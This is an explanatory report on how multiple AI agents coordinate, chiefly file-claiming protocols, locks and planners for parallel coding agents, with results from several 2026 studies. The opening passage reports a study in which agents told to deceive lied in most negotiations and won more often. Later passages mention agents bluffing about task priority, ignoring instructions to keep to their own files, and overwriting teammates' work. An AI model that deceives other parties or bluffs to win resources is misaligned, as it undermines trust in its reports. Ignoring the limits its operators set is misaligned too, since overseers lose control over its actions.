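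An agent that couldn't negotiate won 12.3 per cent of games, compared with 22.2 per cent for an agent that could. This shows that an agent is at a disadvantage if the others can make deals and it can't, but not that talking makes the group better off, since only one player can win.

O'Neill and colleagues then instructed agents to deceive others when necessary. Deception rose from 21 to 83 per cent of negotiations, the share of agreements kept fell from 71 to 62 per cent, and the win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. Lying therefore helped agents win a contest over territory, at least against opponents that accepted most deals without a counteroffer. When the researchers instead told agents to deal with a single partner, the agents kept 77 per cent of their agreements. This is consistent with repeated dealings making promises more reliable, but these agents won only 16.7 per cent of their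 games, a drop that could be due to chance.

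## Claiming files and other shared resources before changing them

Agents that share files can record claims instead of relying on promises. A claim is an announcement that an agent is about to work on a named resource, and other agents respect it by convention or because a program forces them to. Claims are especially useful for coding agents, because programmers now run several at once on the same software, and each agent may take instructions from someone who doesn't know what other people have asked for.

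### How agents working in parallel collide

Suppose two agents each read auth.py, the file that handles logins in a web application. The first adds a security check and saves the file. The second then saves its own version, based on the copy it read earlier, and overwrites the check. Neither agent gets an error message. Because both went ahead with their edits, somebody has to redo the lost work.

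Version-control programs such as Git reduce this risk by giving each agent a separate copy and merging the copies later. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict. AgenticFlict, a study cited in *ATM* (Huang, 2026), collected more than 142,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by coding agents. It simulated more than 107,000 merges and found conflicts in 27.67 per cent of them.

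That figure leaves out changes that merge cleanly but don't work together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent writing a lookup function that returns a list while another writes code that expects a dictionary from it. The edits are in different places, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the program fails when it runs.

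Agents also duplicate work. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a run in which the finished program defined the same four data types in two files, in slightly different forms. Cho and Lee also calculate that two agents each picking one of five files at random will pick the same one 20 per cent of the time. With four agents, the same formula gives an 81 per cent chance that at least two will pick the same file. Agents working on the same project probably collide more often, because they tend to start with the same file.

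### A claim from announcement to commit

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol for agents that answer to different people or organisations. A central program, the coordinator, receives the agents' messages and puts all changes in a single order. Before an agent changes anything, it announces a plan with four main parts:

- its objective, such as fixing a bug
- the resources it will touch
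- a priority
- an expiry time

The coordinator compares the listed resources with those in every other active plan. If two plans overlap, it sends a report to the agents involved, who can each accept or dispute it. If they can't settle the matter, an arbiter, who may be a human, decides. If nobody decides before a deadline, the coordinator rejects further changes to the disputed files.

When an agent finishes its work, it commits the change, which means submitting it as part of the shared version. The commit includes two fingerprints of each file, one from before the change and one from after. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the file changes. If the "before" fingerprint doesn't match the current file, somebody else has changed the file in the meantime, so the coordinator rejects the commit and the agent has to redo its change on the current version.

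Qian and colleagues tried this with two agents that planned to edit the same files. Alice's agent planned to change auth.py and auth_middleware.py to fix a bug in how logins expire. Bob's agent planned to remove duplicated code from those two files and from models.py. The coordinator reported the overlap and asked each agent separately what to do. Both replied that Alice's security fix was more urgent and should go first.

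Alice's agent committed its fix. Bob's agent then tried to commit with the fingerprints of the old files. The coordinator's fingerprint check protected Alice's fix by rejecting the attempt. Bob's agent fetched the new files, redid its work and committed successfully. The agreement settled whose work had to be redone, but did not prevent the rework.

This case was easy because the agents agreed about urgency. Agents can announce any priority without penalty, so one could bluff by calling all its tasks urgent. Qian and colleagues leave a full treatment of dishonest agents to future work.

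Announcing a plan in MPAC doesn't reserve a file, since two overlapping plans can both remain in effect while the agents discuss them. In one of the protocol's two modes, agents change files first and report the changes afterwards, so the fingerprints reveal a collision but don't prevent it.

In a test by Qian and colleagues, three agents reviewing code finished in 132 seconds when they worked one after another and in 27 seconds when they worked in parallel using MPAC. The test didn't include parallel agents that announced nothing, so it doesn't show how much the announcements contributed to the speedup. The researchers also ran each arrangement only once.

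### Why checking and claiming must be one step

Other systems give the agent that claims a file sole use of it. This fails if an agent first checks whether the file is free and then claims it as a separate step:

1. Alice's agent asks whether auth.py is free and learns that it is.
2. Bob's agent asks the same question and gets the same answer.
3. Alice's agent records its claim.
4. Bob's agent records its claim.

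If two agents both check for a claim before either records one, both can follow the rules and still treat the file as theirs. Checking faster shortens the gap between checking and claiming but doesn't remove it. The remedy is an indivisible operation that records a claim only if no other claim exists, and reports success or refusal. The program that keeps the claims finishes one request before it starts the next, so the agent whose request arrives first gets the file. The order of arrival can settle who yields, as in Maynard Smith's animal contests.

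Cho and Lee built a claim operation of this kind into their system, AgentRoom, and compared it with a version in which agents announced their claims as ordinary chat messages. In one of the two chat runs, both agents announced their claims at the same moment, neither noticed the clash, and the resulting program passed no tests. All seven runs with the claim operation succeeded. Nine runs are too few to prove much, since a single failure placed at random among them would fall in the chat group 22 per cent of the time, so the argument for an indivisible step rests on the sequence above.

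Claiming files by message can also lead both agents to give up the same file. In a run with four agents, two each announced that they would write types.ts and transactions.ts. Within 20 seconds, each noticed the clash and withdrew its claim to both files. One had to claim them again 12 seconds later.

Message delays can cause a similar race among drones, which may choose the same gap, but they can avoid this by waiting. A central record of claims removes the need to wait, but the agents then depend on that record. In MPAC, for example, agents that lose contact with the coordinator must stop changing shared files.

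### Advisory and enforced claims

AgentRoom refuses a second claim on a file, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing to a file it hasn't claimed. Cho and Lee examined 65 runs and found that, on average, 11 per cent of the changed files had not been claimed by any agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the finished program averaged 0.67 in runs with changes to unclaimed files and 0.58 in runs without them.

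Breaking the rule can be useful. In one run, an agent found that a line in a teammate's file was blocking the tests, corrected it and apologised. An enforced claim would have prevented the repair. But the comparison doesn't show that ignoring claims improves programs, because runs with unclaimed changes may have gone better for other reasons.

There is also evidence for enforcement. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system that tracks which version of each file an agent has read. When the agent tries to write, STORM rejects the change if any of those versions is out of date, and returns the current content so the agent can try again.

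Liu and colleagues had four agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code for 16 software projects. With STORM, the agents passed an average of 82.5 per cent of a project's tests. Without it, agents told to keep to their own files often ignored the instruction and passed 65.4 per cent, while a single agent passed 66.4 per cent. But with the two other models tested, a single agent averaged slightly higher than the STORM teams, although the teams passed more tests in total.

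STORM briefly reserves a file for the agent whose change it has just rejected, because two agents could otherwise keep making each other's work out of date. Like the turn-taking rule for simulated foragers, this favours the agent that lost last time.

A designer can combine the two approaches by always rejecting changes based on an outdated version of a file, but letting an agent override another's claim if it has read the current version and records its reason.

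### Whole files or smaller parts

A claim on a whole file is simple, but it makes agents wait even when they want to edit unrelated functions. Huang's system lets agents claim parts of a file and work on them at the same time. If the system can't establish that two parts are separate, it makes the agents take turns or blocks the change.

Smaller claims let more agents work at once but leave more dependencies undetected. One agent might change what a login function returns while another edits a function that uses the result. The program breaks even though their claims don't overlap. Claims on whole files have the same weakness if the two functions are in different files. STORM's check can catch some of these cases because it covers the files an agent has read as well as the one it is changing.

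### Crashes and waiting in a circle

If an agent crashes while it holds a claim, the file stays blocked until the claim ends. An expiry time limits the delay, but it can also cause the conflict that claims are meant to prevent if the agent is only slow. Suppose a claim on auth.py lasts five minutes and the work takes eight. After five minutes, a second agent claims the file and starts editing, and three minutes later the first agent saves its version, which conflicts with the second agent's edits.

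Agents can reduce this risk by regularly signalling that they are still running, which renews their claims. In MPAC, the coordinator suspends the plans of an agent that goes silent, and another agent can then ask to take them over. The fingerprint check is still necessary, because the silent agent may return and try to commit.

A running agent may also leave its claimed work undone. In the four-agent run described above, the agent that reclaimed transactions.ts hadn't created it almost five minutes later, so a teammate wrote it.

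Regular signals don't help when agents wait for each other in a circle. Suppose Alice's agent has claimed auth.py and is waiting for models.py, while Bob's agent has claimed models.py and is waiting for auth.py. Both are running normally and keep renewing their claims, so neither ever gets the second file.

One solution is for each agent to claim all its files in a single step and get either all or none of them. Another is for every agent to claim files in the same order, such as alphabetically. Both agents then start with auth.py, and the one that has to wait for it isn't yet holding models.py. AgentRoom avoids the problem by having an agent whose claim fails look for another file to work on instead of waiting.

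The first two solutions require agents to know in advance which files they need, but coding agents often find out only as they work. An agent that holds models.py and then discovers that it also needs auth.py has to release its claim and start again.

### When the edit differs from the claim

An agent may claim one file and then change another, or claim a whole folder to be safe and use only a small part of it. The first problem is easy to detect, because a program can compare the changed files with the claim before accepting a commit. Claiming too much resembles a bluff, since it keeps other agents away from resources the agent won't use. Limiting how many files an agent can hold discourages this.

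*Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes factory agents that register their intentions before acting. In the paper's demonstration, one agent plans a production batch that will use about 92 per cent of the plant's peak electrical load from 14:00 to 16:00. Another intends to keep the load below 80 per cent from 13:00 to 17:00. The system reports the conflict before production starts and suggests delaying the batch until 17:00.

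If the customer cancels the order, the batch no longer has a purpose, but the registered intention may keep blocking others. Markaj and colleagues therefore allow agents to update or withdraw intentions. They do not compare what agents declare with what they do, and leave that to future work.

### A deleted machine that comes back

An agent's objective in claiming a resource can matter as much as which resource it claims. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents managing the same virtual machine, a software-based computer rented from a cloud provider. Agent A wants to delete the machine permanently, while Agent B wants to replace it by deleting and recreating it.

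If B deletes the machine first, A's attempt fails. B then creates the replacement, while A keeps retrying until it deletes the replacement too. If A deletes the machine first, B's attempt fails, and B sees that the machine is gone and creates a new one, which undoes A's work. In both cases, the result depends on timing, and neither agent can tell from the error message that the other wants the opposite.

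Making the agents take turns wouldn't solve this, because A could claim the machine, delete it and release the claim, and B could then claim the same name and create the machine again. Someone has to decide whether the machine should exist, and the agents can raise that question only if their claims state their objectives. A check like MPAC's fingerprints would at least stop A from deleting the replacement by mistake, if A's request specified the original machine and not just its name.

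Li and colleagues are building a system called CloudWeaver that checks operations for conflicts before they reach the provider. It uses locks at several levels rather than a single lock on everything, because most operations don't affect one another. An agent that creates a machine locks that machine and marks the machine's network as having work in progress. Other agents can still create machines in the same network, but none can delete the network until the work is finished. The same arrangement could work for folders and files.

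Some cloud resources can have more than one user. If a disk can be attached to two machines, CloudWeaver can let two agents attach it at the same time and hold back a third.

### How much claims add to a shared workspace

Cho and Lee tested what AgentRoom's tools contribute by having agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a financial ledger. A language model scored the quality of each program from 0 to 1. As a separate check, Cho and Lee ran the programs and counted how many of ten basic functions worked:

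| Arrangement | Quality score | Working functions |
|---|---|---|
| **Two agents with a shared workspace, instructions to cooperate, and tools for claims and messages** | 0.669 | 5.1 |
| **The same without the tools** | 0.588 | 4.7 |
| **Two agents with only a shared workspace** | 0.575 | 4.9 |
| **One agent** | 0.544 | 3.7 |
| **Two agents working separately, with their files combined afterwards** | 0.456 | 1.0 |
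| **Agents working in sequence on analysis, design and code** | 0.333 | 1.5 |

All the arrangements had about the same amount of computing except the single agent, which had as much time as the pairs but only about half the computing. Its score therefore doesn't show whether two agents use a fixed amount of computing better than one.

At equal compute, the full system scored 0.213 higher than agents that worked separately, a difference too large to attribute to chance. When the separate agents' files were combined, one agent's main file often replaced the other's. But the full system differs from the separate agents in several ways, and its tools for claims and messages account for only 0.081 of the 0.213 gain. That is about one standard error, so the true effect of the tools could be zero.

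More than half of the gain in quality, and nearly all of the gain in working functions, came from letting the agents see each other's files. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pairs scored 0.657 with only a shared workspace and 0.662 with the full system. Cho and Lee conclude that coordination is the key design choice, but their data support sharing a workspace much more strongly than claiming files.

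In tests of AgentRoom, single agents gave up early in 31 per cent of runs across four tasks, compared with 5 per cent for pairs using the system. If two agents gave up independently, both would do so in about 9 per cent of runs. Having a second agent could therefore explain most of the improvement, even if the agents made no claims.

The quality score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four, about the same as or lower than the score with one. The number of messages rose steeply with more agents, but Cho and Lee did not test whether this caused the decline.

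### What talking achieved between separately owned agents

The agents in AgentRoom worked on one shared project, but Mediratta and colleagues studied agents whose owners had given them separate tasks in the same codebase. In 85 pairs of "contradictory" tasks, both agents had to change the same code, and their solutions would clash unless the agents designed them together. In 70 pairs of "complementary" tasks, the agents had to agree on an interface, such as a function's name and what it returns. A pair succeeded only if the combined code met both owners' requirements.

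They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the 155 pairs, and six combinations of other models and coding programs on all of them. The table gives the percentage of successful pairs:

| Arrangement | Opus, contradictory | Opus, complementary | Six others, contradictory | Six others, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent does both tasks** | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| **Second agent starts when the first has finished** | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
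| **In parallel, unaware of each other** | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| **In parallel, aware of each other** | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| **In parallel, with messages** | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| **In parallel, with messages and each other's task** | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

Knowing about the other agent made little difference on its own. Messages helped more with complementary tasks, where the agents only had to agree on an interface, than with contradictory ones, where they had to design the same piece of code together. For the six other combinations, messages raised the success rate by 13 points on complementary tasks and 5 points on contradictory ones, compared with agents unaware of each other.

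Timing was a large part of the problem. Most Opus agents sent messages before they started editing, usually about the right piece of code. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read less than a quarter before making their own first edit. Agents checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of their work. A program that blocks an agent's writes until it has read its messages would address this directly.

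When the agents also knew each other's task, they named one agent as the owner of the disputed code in 85 per cent of their conversations about contradictory tasks. Merge conflicts fell from 67 to 18 per cent of runs. Of the runs with a named owner, 61 per cent succeeded, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. The 29 per cent figure probably comes from fewer than ten runs, and pairs that agreed on an owner may have had easier tasks. Still, naming an owner is in effect a way of claiming the code, and it worked here without a tool to enforce it.

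In 15 per cent of the conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew. This resolves a conflict over a file, but it loses the benefit of having two agents.

Claims that end with the commit also don't protect finished work. When the second agent started after the first had finished, it overwrote much of the first agent's code in 23 per cent of handovers on contradictory tasks. Showing it the history of earlier edits made this more common, apparently because it treated the first agent's changes as failed attempts at its own task. The second agent also needs to know what the earlier change was for, and a test that fails if someone removes the change would protect it better than a claim.

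Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so their failure rates don't show how often separately owned agents clash in ordinary work.

### What a planner did better

A central planner can avoid late messages by deciding who does what before anyone starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) uses a benchmark called NP-Bench to compare such a planner with warnings and with no coordination. The planner receives a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces each task relies on. It schedules tasks at different times if they need the same file, and merges a change to an interface before the code that uses that interface.

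In nine simulated scenarios, the agents' work merged and passed its checks once without coordination, four times with warnings and nine times with the planner. Warnings worked as well as planning when one task followed another, but when agents worked at the same time, the warning came only after the agent had made its edit. The planner's perfect score is unsurprising because agents that keep to separate files can't cause merge conflicts.

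The tests with real models are more informative. One agent renamed an invoice field and changed its unit from dollars to cents, while another wrote code that used the field. The two changes merged cleanly, but the program was wrong unless the second agent adapted. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs without coordination and all 15 with warnings, but succeeded in all 15 with the planner. With the planner, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. Both failed every time without it.

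These results don't show that scheduling is inherently better than warning. The warning said only that a teammate might be editing a file, whereas the planner told the agent the exact new field. A warning with the same detail might have worked if it had arrived in time. Muku, who built the planner, acknowledges that the test doesn't separate the effects of timing and content.

In another test, the planner told five agents to stay out of a file, and all of them did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if each agent had a 40 per cent chance of disobeying, all five would still obey 8 per cent of the time.

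Mediratta and colleagues also tested central control, with one agent receiving both tasks and delegating each to a separate assistant. With Opus, this succeeded on 58 per cent of contradictory pairs, compared with 32 per cent for the best messaging arrangement. On complementary pairs, both methods reached 77 per cent. With the six other combinations, delegation succeeded on 59 per cent of complementary pairs, compared with 66 per cent for agents that exchanged messages. A central agent that knows both tasks therefore has the clearest advantage when the tasks require changes to the same code.

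Planning also depends on information that separate owners may not have or may not share. Muku entered the files for each task by hand, and the planner doesn't revise its schedule if an agent finds partway through a task that it needs another file. Mediratta and colleagues add that collecting every request in one place would create a bottleneck in a project with thousands of contributors.
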